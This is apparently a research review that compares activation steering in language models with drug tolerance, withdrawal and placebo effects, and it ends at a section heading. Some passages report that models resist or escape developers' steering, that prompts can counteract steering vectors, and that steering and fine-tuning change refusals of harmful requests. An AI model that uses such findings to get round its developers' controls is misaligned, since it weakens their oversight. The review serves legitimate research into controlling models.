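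In 1996, the psychiatrists Steven Hyman and Eric Nestler called a drug's immediate action on its target "initiation" and argued that many of the drug's lasting effects, including therapeutic benefit, tolerance and dependence, come from the nervous system's adaptation to repeated doses.

### What can change in a model with frozen weights

A model with frozen weights can't adapt in this way. The software adds the same vector at the ten-thousandth token as at the first, and no component becomes scarcer or less sensitive because it has already responded. A new conversation also starts with no trace of the old one, whereas a patient who is tolerant to morphine in the evening is still tolerant the next morning.

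The text does change, however. At turn 20 the model is reading thousands of tokens that weren't there at turn 1, so the residual stream is in a different state when the vector arrives. A steering vector could then seem to wear off in at least three ways:

- **Fading:** the target behaviour becomes weaker although the text stays sound.
- **Accumulation:** damage builds up in the text until the behaviour is no longer useful.
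- **Recovery:** the model breaks away from the steered behaviour and returns to the user's request.

### A concept that faded over ten turns

The clearest case of fading comes from *DIAL* (2026), which steers with a small trained network instead of a fixed vector. The network reads a written instruction, such as "Write like Shakespeare", and computes a separate adjustment for each token. *DIAL* tested this in Gemma-2-9B on 100 concepts, using conversations of ten requests, and had two language models score how strongly each reply expressed the concept.

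Although the network steered throughout, the average score fell from 1.55 out of 2 in the first turn to 1.13 in the second and 0.69 in the tenth. Harder requests don't fully explain the drop, because from the second turn on, replies scored 0.65 points lower than replies to the same requests asked on their own.

The effect of a written instruction given only in the first turn faded faster, with the score falling from 1.44 to 0.64 and then 0.20, close to the unsteered score of 0.16. An instruction repeated in every turn still scored 1.27 in the tenth turn, well above steering alone. Combining the repeated instruction with steering gave 1.62.

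This fading would look just like tolerance to the user, but it happened largely because the network was trained only on single requests. The researchers trained another version with one to four unrelated earlier turns placed before half of the requests. The new version's overall score, which also counts fluency and relevance, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, while the original's had fallen to 0.75 by the tenth. Because the network sets the size of each push, the original's pushes may also have shrunk as the conversation grew. That would be like a pump delivering less of a drug, rather than a patient responding less to it. A fixed vector stays the same size, though its effect may still change.

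### A 20-turn conversation that filled with loops

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tested fixed vectors in Qwen3-8B over 20-turn conversations. The researchers ran 30 conversations with each method, covering five concepts, with follow-up questions that depended on earlier turns. A language model judged whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. The paper's own method, CCS, removes from a concept's vector the directions that the concept shares with other concepts. The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

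| Method | Expressed the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Written instruction | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

The written instruction's effect faded while the text stayed fluent, but the averaged vector kept producing the concept while the text broke down into repetition loops. The last column alone could make it look as if both had worn off.

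The steady 50% isn't conclusive by itself, since a reply that repeats one phrase about islands still mentions islands. Among the fluent replies, about 55% expressed the concept at the start (36 out of 65) and about 77% in the last three turns (10 out of 13). The rise means little with so few fluent replies at the end, but nothing here suggests that the vector's effect weakened.

The averaged vector's decline resembles drug accumulation more than tolerance. If half of each daily dose remains in the body when the patient takes the next, the amount after each dose goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2. A dose that was harmless on the first day can therefore cause side effects a week later. In a steered model, the vector doesn't build up, because each token receives one push, but the steered text does, and a phrase becomes more likely to appear again after it has appeared several times.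 A drug given at a steady rate usually levels off because the body removes more of it as the amount rises, but text stays in a conversation unless the software cuts old turns, so the repetition may keep getting worse.

The choice of strength probably contributed. The researchers set each method's strength by its score on the first turn, when about a third of the averaged vector's replies already failed on fluency. That vector started near the upper end of its usable range and might have lasted longer at a lower strength. A strength that passes a test on single answers may be too high for a long conversation.

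A larger model had a milder version of the same problem. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested Llama-3.3-70B with instructions to be dishonest or dismissive, and steered it back towards honesty or compassion while a second copy of the model played the user. The steered trait lasted throughout all the conversations, five turns for honesty and ten for compassion. But a fixed push on every token caused the most repetition, and it made the text less coherent in the compassion conversations. Two methods that push only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a threshold caused less repetition and kept the text coherent. Unsteered conversations also become more repetitive as they grow, so testers need them for comparison.

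### Steering only the first few tokens

If steered text causes the damage, steering fewer tokens may limit it. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B only at the paragraph breaks in its reasoning, to discourage it from rechecking its work. On school mathematics problems, this cut the length by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. We can't tell from the total length whether later pushes had less effect than earlier ones. At full strength, where each push had the same norm as the residual stream, the model switched into Chinese in 37% of attempts at competition problems.

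Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, stopped steering much earlier. They steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, and let the model write the rest unsteered. They tested four Qwen and OLMo models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, steering for safety, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the answer to a mathematics problem. Short steering often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to general ability, though steering every token was sometimes more effective.

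The formatting results are the most informative because the format of a final answer appears only after the model has finished reasoning, long after the steering has stopped. A refusal, by contrast, can follow almost automatically once the model has written "Sorry".

Zhu and Zhu also worked out when one strong push can replace many weak ones. The attention step gives each earlier token a weight. If a vector at strength $\lambda$ steers a set of tokens $S$, the matching strength for a single token $j$ in that set is approximately

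$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$. For five tokens with equal weights and a strength of 0.1, the single push needs a strength of 0.5. In OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength gave the closest match of those tested, but only in the output of the attention step. The best strength for behaviour can differ, because repeated pushes also alter everything the model computes afterwards.

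Zhu and Zhu leave open how the effect persists. The KV cache, which still holds results computed from the steered tokens, may carry it forward, or the text already written may be enough. Researchers could test this by having the unsteered model continue the same text with a freshly computed cache. If the behaviour persists, the text is enough to sustain it without the old cache.

These tests covered single answers, and the effect of brief steering may not last through a conversation. *DIAL* also trained a model to read its instruction from a line at the start of a reply. When that line appeared only in the first reply, the concept score fell from 1.62 to 0.46 by the second turn. Steering the first few tokens of every reply seems more promising than steering only the first reply, but it needs to be tested separately.

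### Models that correct themselves while steered

Llama-3.3-70B sometimes returns to the user's question while the vector is still active. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* measured how often this happens in five models. The researchers gave the models 38 everyday requests, such as how to organise a closet, and steered every token of the answer with an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature. They set the strength separately for each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100 for answering the question and avoiding the steered topic. Another language model looked for explicit restarts, such as "Wait, that's not right", and scored the text before and after. An answer counted as a recovery if it contained a restart and its last attempt scored higher than its first.

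In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The new explanation scored 75, up from 0, but still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and recovered in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, recovered in less than 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 unsteered trials, so steering was responsible for the restarts. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6% in Llama-3.3-70B, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. Llama-3.3-70B may not have recovered more often because of its size, since it also differs from the other models in training and, in three cases, in design.

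Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths. This makes sense because weak steering leaves little to correct, while strong steering leaves the model unable to write a coherent correction. There is little evidence for the exact peak, however, because the researchers tried ten strengths with about 226 answers each, and the highest recovery rate was 1.0%, or roughly two answers.

To look for a cause inside the model, the researchers compared its activations on answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one, and identified 26 features. When they removed all 26 during steering by setting them to zero, the recovery rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. When they instead removed random features that were similarly active, the rate was 4.2%, and the difference from 3.8% could be chance. The 26 features therefore seem to contribute, but nearly three quarters of the recoveries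 happened without them. About half of the features were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, so they are not all just detectors of off-topic text. On 20 new questions, removing the 26 features lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, but with about 240 answers in each condition, that is a difference of only three recoveries.

The model could restart because it detects interference with its activations, or just because its text so far is off topic. To separate these explanations, the researchers used a prefilling control, in which they gave the unsteered model the opening of a steered, off-topic answer as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of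 those restarts helped. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes the correction harder. This further weakens the earlier comparison with someone resisting LSD.

A restart doesn't explain how the model then stays on topic, since the vector is still pushing it away. Recent on-topic text might be enough to hold it there. To check, the researchers used 447 recoveries and compared three kinds of steered text, scored for relevance out of 100:

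| Steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
| With no text before it | 8.7 |
| After on-topic text as long as the correction | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after restarting | 54.5 |

On-topic text accounted for roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from resistance inside the model or from the wording of the correction, which could be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text. Selection probably explains part of it too, because the researchers chose these 447 answers because the model had recovered in them, whereas the text it wrote after the on-topic opening included both failures and successes.

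Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. A standing instruction to stay on topic may therefore counteract a developer's steering vector.

All these vectors pushed towards concrete, irrelevant subjects. The researchers mostly left out features with abstract labels because models have trouble recognising that kind of steering as abnormal. A vector for honesty or caution may therefore cause fewer restarts, but nobody has shown that yet. The test also missed silent recoveries. The researchers tried using a language model to judge gradual returns to the topic, but the one person who checked a sample of its ratings gave the answers it had rated 8 or higher an average of only 3.3 out of 10.

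### Telling fading, accumulation and recovery apart

Testers should run conversations at least as long as those they expect from users, and score the target behaviour, fluency and repetition separately at every turn. They should also repeat each request from late in the conversation in a fresh one, with the same steering. If the behaviour is strong in the fresh conversation but weak in the long one, the earlier text has weakened the vector's effect. If it is weak in both, the request is a poor match for the vector.

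Testers can then vary the history and the current steering separately. They can save two versions of a 20-turn conversation, one steered and one not, and generate the next reply in each with steering on and off.

| Earlier turns | Steering now | What the reply can show |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Off | How the model handles a long conversation on its own |
| Unsteered | On | Fading, if the behaviour is weaker than in a fresh conversation |
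| Steered | Off | Accumulation, if the text still loops |
| Steered | On | What users will get |

When steering is turned off for a reply that follows steered turns, testers should generate that reply once with the saved KV cache and once with a cache recomputed from the text. If only the saved cache produces loops, the stored activations are causing them, and recomputing the cache may fix the problem. If both produce loops, the text is the cause. For methods that set their own steering strength, testers should also record the size of the change steering makes at each turn, relative to the residual stream.

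To find recoveries, testers can search the answers for restarts and read the text around each one, along with a sample of answers that have no restart. They can then give the off-topic openings to the unsteered model, as in the prefilling control. Small samples are inadequate because, at a recovery rate of 1%, 100 answers have a 37% chance of containing no recoveries.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the effect is fading, testers can repeat a written instruction in each turn or try a slightly higher strength within the tested range. If it is accumulating, they should lower the strength, steer fewer tokens or start a new conversation, because raising the strength would probably make the loops worse. Frequent recoveries suggest that the vector is pulling the model away from what the user asked, so it's worth checking the vector and any standing instructions before changing the strength.

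## What happens when a model is trained during or after steering

A model with frozen weights is the same as it was before steering once the vector is off and a new conversation begins. But if developers fine-tune a model while steering it, the weights adjust to the vector, and removing the vector may shift the behaviour past its starting point, in the opposite direction to the steering. Patients can have a similar problem when they stop taking a drug their brain has adapted to.

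### Stopping a drug

People who stop an antidepressant may feel dizzy, sick, sleepless or on edge within a few days. The guideline *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* estimates that this happens to up to half of long-term users. The symptoms usually pass within weeks but last months for some patients. Drugs that leave the body quickly, such as paroxetine, tend to cause more of them. The usual explanation is that the brain adapted to the drug and needs time to adapt back. Some symptoms are a rebound, the opposite of the drug's effect, such as anxiety in someone whose drug relieved it. Others are new, such as the electric "zaps" some patients describe.

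A patient who feels worse after stopping an antidepressant may be in withdrawal, but they may also be relapsing or feel worse because they expect to, so a control group is needed. In *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?*, 50% of the patients who stopped reported four or more symptoms from a standard checklist, compared with 21% of the control group. The difference suggests that 29% of those who stopped had withdrawal, but the plausible range was 8% to 72%.

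Reviews that combine many trials disagree too. Henssler and colleagues pooled 62 groups of patients and found that 31% had at least one symptom after stopping an antidepressant, or about 15% after subtracting the rate among people who stopped a placebo. Only 3% had severe symptoms. Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*, objected that most of these trials recorded only the symptoms patients happened to mention. They kept the five studies that had asked systematically, which covered 601 of the 12,603 patients, and found that 55% had symptoms. Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025), in *Double counting, double standards*, replied that this excluded nearly all the patients and ignored the placebo results. Moncrieff and colleagues answered in *False reassurances based on inadequate data not helpful* that having many studies doesn't make up for their poor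 quality.

Both sides have a point, because the 55% includes symptoms that people would have had anyway, and the 15% comes mostly from people who had taken the drug for only a few months. About half of British users have taken theirs for more than a year.

Researchers have looked directly for the brain's adaptation to antipsychotics, which block D2 receptors. Opioids can reduce the number of receptors, but under the dopamine supersensitivity hypothesis, blocking D2 receptors for a long time may make them more numerous or more sensitive. Normal amounts of dopamine would then act too strongly when the drug is gone, and psychosis could return. According to *Alterations of Dopamine D2 Receptors and Related Receptor-Interacting Proteins in Schizophrenia*, many animal studies have found the increase in receptors, although in some rats it appeared mainly in the week after the drug was stopped.

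In *Dopamine D2/3R availability after discontinuation of antipsychotic treatment*, De Beer, de Vries and colleagues (2025) used PET scans to measure how much tracer the D2/3 receptors in the striatum could bind. The 22 participants had recovered from a first psychosis and had just tapered off their medication. Sixteen had taken a D2 blocker and six had taken aripiprazole, a partial agonist.

| Group | One week after stopping | Six to eight weeks after |
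|---|---|---|
| D2 blocker | 3.98 | 3.88 |
| Aripiprazole | 2.76 | 4.21 |
| Healthy controls, scanned once | 3.62 | |

Thirteen of the 16 people who stopped a blocker relapsed within a year, compared with one of the six who stopped aripiprazole. The one-week scans fit the hypothesis, since receptor availability was about 10% higher after a blocker than in the controls. The later scans fit less well, because the aripiprazole group had the highest availability but few relapses. Only 13 people had a usable second scan, partly because six had relapsed or restarted treatment. Dopamine also competes with the tracer, so the scans don't directly measure the number of receptors. The drugs were not randomly assigned.

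Earlier human studies conflict. One found 30% more available receptors in nine patients two weeks after they stopped medication, and another found no difference in 25 patients after seven weeks. If supersensitivity caused relapses, stopping abruptly should cause more of them than stopping gradually, but *The neurobiology of treatment-resistant schizophrenia* cites a meta-analysis that found no difference. *Targeted Treatment of Schizophrenia Symptoms as They Manifest, or Continuous Treatment* acknowledges that even the gradual withdrawals may have been too fast. It also suggests that doctors mistake some withdrawal effects for relapse, because some antipsychotics block the neurotransmitter acetylcholine and stopping them can cause a general malaise. The evidence that the brain adapts to D2 blockade is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this adaptation causes relapse.

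### A one-number model of compensation

The following toy model is an illustration, not a description of a real brain or language model. A behaviour has a strength of $w + s$, where $w$ is the contribution of the weights and $s$ is the contribution of steering. Training pulls the total towards a target of 1, the level in the training examples. Each step removes half the remaining error:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - 0.5\,(w + s - 1)$$

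Suppose $w$ starts at 0 and steering adds 0.6. The total is 0.4 too low, so $w$ rises to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, and settles at 0.4. If the developer then removes the steering, the total falls to 0.4. If steering adds 1.5 instead, the total starts too high and $w$ falls to −0.5.

| Steering during training | Weights after training | Behaviour once steering is off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
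| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5, with $w$ frozen | 0 | 0 |

With $w$ frozen, the behaviour stays at 1.5 while steering is on and returns to 0 when it stops, because nothing has adapted.

The same arithmetic gives a simple picture of rebound. Suppose the brain normally keeps a signal at 1 and a drug subtracts 0.6. The brain compensates by raising its own contribution to 1.6. When the drug is gone, the signal jumps to 1.6 and stays too high until the brain readjusts.

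Treating $w$ and $s$ as interchangeable is a reasonable approximation for small changes. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small update to a feedforward step's weights can have nearly the same effect on the output as a suitable shift in its activations. But that shift must be able to vary with the input, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector every time. Training can also change weights in some ways that steering can't reproduce, so a real model can compensate in more ways than a single number can.

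### Adding a trait so that the model learns less of it

Preventative steering deliberately uses this compensation. A developer may need to fine-tune a model on examples that are useful but also show an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy. The developer adds the sycophancy vector during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training builds less of it into the weights. In the toy model, this is the row where steering adds 1 and the weights stay at 0.

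Chen, Arditi and colleagues tested preventative steering with averaged vectors in their 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*. It suppressed traits such as malice, sycophancy and hallucination in models trained on data that would normally produce them, and largely preserved general knowledge as measured by MMLU.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Learning unfamiliar facts can make a model more likely to invent things, because its earlier training supports neither the new facts nor the inventions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93%. Chen and Arditi then compared two ways of bringing hallucination back to its original level. Steering against hallucination after training cut accuracy to 37%, whereas preventative steering left accuracy at 79%.

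Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, examined how the method works. They fine-tuned the same model on cruel and manipulative advice, then had a language model score its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding an evil vector at one layer during training reduced it to 63.3 at a strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9, all measured with the vector removed. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect at strength 2.

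The stronger settings also blocked harmless learning. When the researchers put all the training answers in capital letters, ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that wrote 99% of its letters as capitals. With preventative steering, the figure was 51% at a strength of 2 and 12% at 3. Nobody meant the vector to involve capitals, so a developer has to check what else the model failed to learn.

Grant and colleagues also looked for the strength at which the vector supplies as much of the trait as the examples contain. Before fine-tuning, they added the vector at different strengths and measured how well the model predicted the malicious answers. It predicted them best at 0.75. Above roughly that strength, training pushed the activations away from the evil direction instead of towards it, just as $w$ falls in the toy model when $s$ exceeds 1.

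By that logic, a strength of 1 should have prevented the trait completely, but the model still scored 63.3. A real model can evidently learn the trait in ways other than moving along this one direction. In shorter training runs without steering, removing the part of the training signal along the evil direction barely lowered the score, from 90.0 to 89.6. Reversing that part at every layer cut the score to 0.5. The push along the vector therefore matters, but cancelling it isn't enough to prevent the trait.

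### Whether removing the vector causes an overshoot

Chen and Arditi's clearest evidence of overshoot comes from training on harmless data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on correct medical answers, and separately on answers it had written itself, and neither set taught it bad traits. When they added the sycophancy or hallucination vector during training and then removed it, the trait fell from its original level to about zero. In the toy model, the training target here is Qwen's existing behaviour, so any steering towards the trait makes the weights compensate in the other direction.

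Reducing sycophancy and hallucination may be welcome, but a trait worth keeping could be reduced in the same way. Grant and colleagues trained a model to be optimistic, then trained it again on the same data with an optimism vector. Its optimism score ended at 72.1, slightly below the original model's 77.7.

They also looked for overshoot inside the model by measuring activations along the evil direction with the vector removed. Only the differences between these measurements are meaningful. The original model averaged −22.8. Ordinary fine-tuning moved it towards evil, to −16.8, and preventative steering at strength 2 moved it away, to −30.2. Yet the steered model scored 33.3 for evil in its behaviour, while the original scored close to zero. Activations along one direction can overshoot even when the behaviour hasn't returned to its starting point, so measuring them can't replace reading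 the model's answers.

Developers can get a similar effect with inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model to show the trait during training and drop the instruction afterwards. When Grant and colleagues used a set of three such instructions, the activations ended slightly closer to evil than in the original model, so there was no overshoot along that direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single instruction reduced the evil score to 0.9, against 55.8 for preventative steering at the setting chosen for comparison. But a single instruction also meant that Qwen2.5-7B learned almost none of the capitals.

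Preventative steering may not protect a model from later training. When Grant and colleagues ran the same examples without the vector at the end of training, the training signal pointed more clearly towards evil than it had at the start, with an average cosine similarity of 0.031 instead of 0.012. Further training on similar data without the vector might therefore still teach the model the trait.

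At steering strengths of 100 and above, the evil score was at most 0.3, but only because the model had stopped producing coherent text.

### Side effects on refusals

MMLU scores don't show whether preventative steering is safe. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three models and two traits, at strengths from 0 to 3. They used three collections of harmful requests, including HarmBench. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer, without steering and at strength 3.

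| Model | Trained on hallucination data | Trained on sycophancy data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 22% | 8% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% → 4% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% → 6% | 48% → 48% |

MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points as the strength changed, and the text stayed coherent. Someone who checked only those measures would have missed changes of up to 85 points in harmful compliance.

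The hallucination vector changed refusals more than it changed hallucination, which remained at 70% or more in all three models. Fine-tuning itself seems to have weakened refusals badly, and much of the vector's effect on them was probably to reduce that damage. If adding the vector weakens refusals, training may have compensated by adjusting the weights to strengthen them. Adding the vector to the original models and measuring their refusals would test this explanation.

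The results for sycophancy depended on the test. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one collection, fell slightly on another and didn't change on HarmBench. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and gave no confidence intervals, so the small shifts could be chance. The large drops after hallucination training are less likely to be. But all three tests measured only responses to harmful requests, so a model that had also begun to refuse harmless ones would have scored as equally safe.

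### Fine-tuning a model with steering built in

Developers can also build some kinds of steering into a model's weights before releasing it, and whoever downloads the model may then fine-tune it for another purpose. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether the steering survives. To make answers shorter, they strengthened whatever certain layers already wrote along a "brevity" direction:

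$$W' = W + a\,d\,d^{\top} W$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of weights that writes to the residual stream, $d$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $a$ sets how much to strengthen it. If a layer would have written 3 units along $d$, an $a$ of 0.5 makes it write 4.5. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, this change adds nothing when the layer writes nothing along $d$.

Glass and colleagues edited five models with 3 to 14 billion weights and asked each for brief explanations. The edit cut the average answer from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. They then trained the edited models with either supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to imitate example answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a separate model scored highly. The table gives average answer lengths in tokens.

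| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

Brevity survived reinforcement learning in all five models. Unedited models given the same training still averaged 95.9 tokens, so the training alone doesn't explain this. After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models stayed brief, Qwen lost most of the effect and SOLAR lost all of it. Qwen's loss was only about 10 tokens because its answers were so short to begin with, but SOLAR's reversal is clear. The two kinds of training used different data, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally preserves the effects of such edits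 better.

Training barely undid the edit to SOLAR's weights. The researchers measured how strongly the weights wrote along the steered direction before the edit, after it and after training. Across all 20 training runs, training undid an average of 0.4% of the edit, as it would if the three values were 10, 15 and 14.98. When SOLAR had been edited for brevity and then trained with supervised fine-tuning, the figure never exceeded 0.1%, even though its answers had returned to full length. In a separate experiment on refusals, the original behaviour also returned more strongly when the training examples directly rewarded it.

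Training must therefore have compensated elsewhere in the weights. This can happen in the toy model, where $w$ can bring the total back to its target while $s$ stays the same. Glass and colleagues didn't trace which parts of the models had changed. They suspect that applying the same edit again might not restore the effect, because the model may no longer produce the behaviour through that direction. A developer can't tell whether the edit still works by checking that it is intact in the weights.

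### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Brains and models can both compensate for an outside influence, and both can overshoot when it ends. A brain cell tends to restore its normal level of activity, called a set point, whether or not that is good for the patient. But a language model has no set point, and its weights change only during training, when they move towards whatever the training examples or rewards favour. Training on harmless data most resembles drug rebound because the examples match how the model already behaves.

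SOLAR and the Llama models received the same supervised training, but only SOLAR's answers became long again, so the training signal doesn't fully explain the change. Glass and colleagues suggest that differences in the models' design or earlier training might explain it, but they didn't test this.

Compensation also ends differently in brains and models. After a patient stops a drug, the brain can slowly readjust, which is why doctors often reduce the dose in stages. A model that has overshot stays that way until someone trains it again. Gradually reducing the vector while training continues could even defeat the purpose of preventative steering. In the toy model, as $s$ falls from 1 to 0, $w$ rises from 0 to 1 and the model learns the trait that the steering was meant to keep out.

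### When to retest

After preventative steering, developers should test the model as soon as they have removed the vector. They should compare it with the original model and with one trained on the same data without steering. Tang and colleagues' results show that, without the second comparison, developers can't tell whether a change in refusals came from the vector or from the data. The tests should cover the unwanted trait, its opposite, and whatever the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The scale must allow scores lower than the starting score, or the tests won't detect an overshoot.

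The test conversations should include the standing instructions used in training. When Grant and colleagues changed those instructions, their steered model's evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8. A developer who tested only with the new instructions would have missed most of the remaining trait.

A model with built-in steering needs retesting after any further fine-tuning, even when the new data seem unrelated to the steered behaviour. In Glass and colleagues' refusal experiment, only about one training example in a thousand opposed the edit. Providers who release such a model should tell users what to test and publish the original scores, because users will retrain it. If the steering runs as separate software, the developer can make a new vector from the retrained model, but must then find its usable range again.

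## Using placebo controls and the model's own reports

In psychiatric trials, the main result is often patients' accounts of their own moods, which can change just because the patients expect to feel better. A language model can also generate descriptions of how steering affects it, but a prompt that mentions steering may be enough to produce them. Drug researchers use placebos to deal with this problem, and some steering researchers have begun to do the same.

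### What placebo groups and blinding control for

People with depression often improve without an effective drug. Many join a trial when they feel at their worst and would have felt better a month later anyway. They also get regular attention from staff and expect the treatment to help. All of this is also true of the placebo group, who take an inactive pill. If the drug group improves by 10 points on a depression scale and the placebo group by 8, the drug added 2 points.

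That subtraction works only if both groups expect the same benefit. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their raters are told who is taking the drug, but side effects can reveal it. Older antidepressants often cause a dry mouth, and almost anyone who takes a full dose of MDMA notices. If patients who feel sure they have the real drug improve by an extra point because of that belief, half of the 2-point difference comes from expectation.

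Some researchers have used an active placebo, such as a low dose of atropine, which dries the mouth but doesn't treat depression. Others ask patients to guess which treatment they had. Patients may guess "drug" because they feel better, so a correct guess doesn't prove that side effects broke the blinding. It helps to ask before any benefit is likely.

A prompt can affect a model in the way that expectation affects a patient taking a placebo, although a model has no illness that might clear up by itself. A model told that it has taken LSD may write like someone on LSD even when no steering vector is active.

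### Asking an animal which drug it received

Animals can't describe how a drug feels, so pharmacologists train them to signal whether they have received it. In a drug-discrimination test, a rat has two levers. After an injection of the drug, only the left lever delivers food, and after an injection of salt water, only the right one does. With enough training, most rats press the correct lever at the start of a session, before any food has arrived.

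Researchers can then inject a new compound and see which lever the rat presses. If a rat trained on LSD presses the LSD lever, the new compound probably has similar effects. If a drug that blocks serotonin 5-HT2A receptors makes the rat press the other lever after a dose of LSD, those receptors are probably involved in LSD's effects.

The rat may be using some other clue, such as the smell an earlier rat left on a lever, so researchers vary the correct lever from rat to rat. A rat may also have learned only to press left whenever it feels unusual. Researchers can test this by adding a third lever, so that one is correct for LSD, another for amphetamine and the third for salt water. The rat then can't choose correctly between the two drugs just by noticing that it feels different.

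### Two models that could steer themselves

In June 2026, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Machinic Psychopharmacology*. They gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B a tool that let the models apply any of 40 steering vectors to themselves. They did most of the work in two or three days at a hackathon and describe the code as "fairly heavily vibe coded", meaning AI wrote much of it. They warn readers to expect rough edges.

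The vectors covered emotions, states such as focus, attitudes such as honesty, and real and fictional drugs. Black and Bloom used the averaging method to make each vector from a set of neutral stories and about 150 stories told by a narrator in the relevant state. The "fentanyl" vector therefore represents writing about fentanyl, not the drug's action on opioid receptors.

In the free-choice test, the models could use one tool to take any vector at any dose and a second tool to remove the steering. In early runs, they often steered themselves so strongly that they could no longer call the second tool, so the researchers added a monitor that intervened when the text became incoherent. The placebo arm used the same prompts and tools with the steering turned off.

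Both models most often picked "creative", "focused" and "curious", each about twice as often as any other vector. A model's first pick can reflect only the names and descriptions, since no vector has acted yet, but later picks can also reflect the steering. Qwen3-8B chose unpleasant vectors, such as "melancholic" and "dissociated", about three times as often under real steering as under placebo. Black and Bloom tested this difference by randomly reassigning the labels "real" and "placebo" among the runs, and found that one that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Qwen3-32B showed no clear difference.

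This is weak evidence that the smaller model preferred unpleasant states, because a vector made from gloomy stories should make gloomy words more likely, including the names of other gloomy vectors.

Under placebo, the models often wrote as if they were intoxicated. Human writing contains many accounts of drug use, which a model can imitate when it sees a drug's name. A vivid description of a vector's effects is therefore not evidence that the vector did anything.

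### Identifying a hidden vector

Black and Bloom tested whether the models could recognise a vector without its name by labelling each one "d1". In the stricter version of the test, they wrote the whole conversation in advance, with a placeholder in place of the model's reply, so the model could not infer the answer from text it had written while steered. They steered the tokens of that conversation, switched the steering off, and asked the model to choose among ten descriptions. The score was the probability the model gave to the correct description, so guessing would score 10%.

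The only trace of the vector was now in the KV cache. The researchers asked the question once with the steered cache and once after clearing the steering from it, a comparison adapted from *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026). With the cleared cache, both models scored near chance. The steered cache raised the probability of the right answer by as much as 14.3 percentage points in Qwen3-32B and 8.2 in Qwen3-8B, so even the larger model assigned the right answer only about a quarter of the probability.

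Qwen3-32B did best when the prompt included a short essay arguing that language models can examine their own activations. The essay widened the gap by 4.5 points in that model and by 1.6 in Qwen3-8B. Results also varied greatly between vectors. In Qwen3-8B, the gap averaged 14 points for pleasant vectors and 5 for unpleasant ones. The researchers set each vector's default strength to the one that gave the best identification in a small trial run, so other strengths might do worse.

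The cache carried information about the vector, but the model could have used it without examining its own state. Stored results from a "blissful" vector might make any option that mentions bliss more likely. Researchers could test this by showing the model the same ten options and asking it to pick one at random. If the correct option's probability rose just as much, the original answers wouldn't count as reports about the model's state.

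In another version, the models could take the hidden vector, write freely and then describe its effects. Clearing the cache barely changed the quality of these descriptions, probably because the steered text already contained whatever clues there were.

### Self-steering during maths problems

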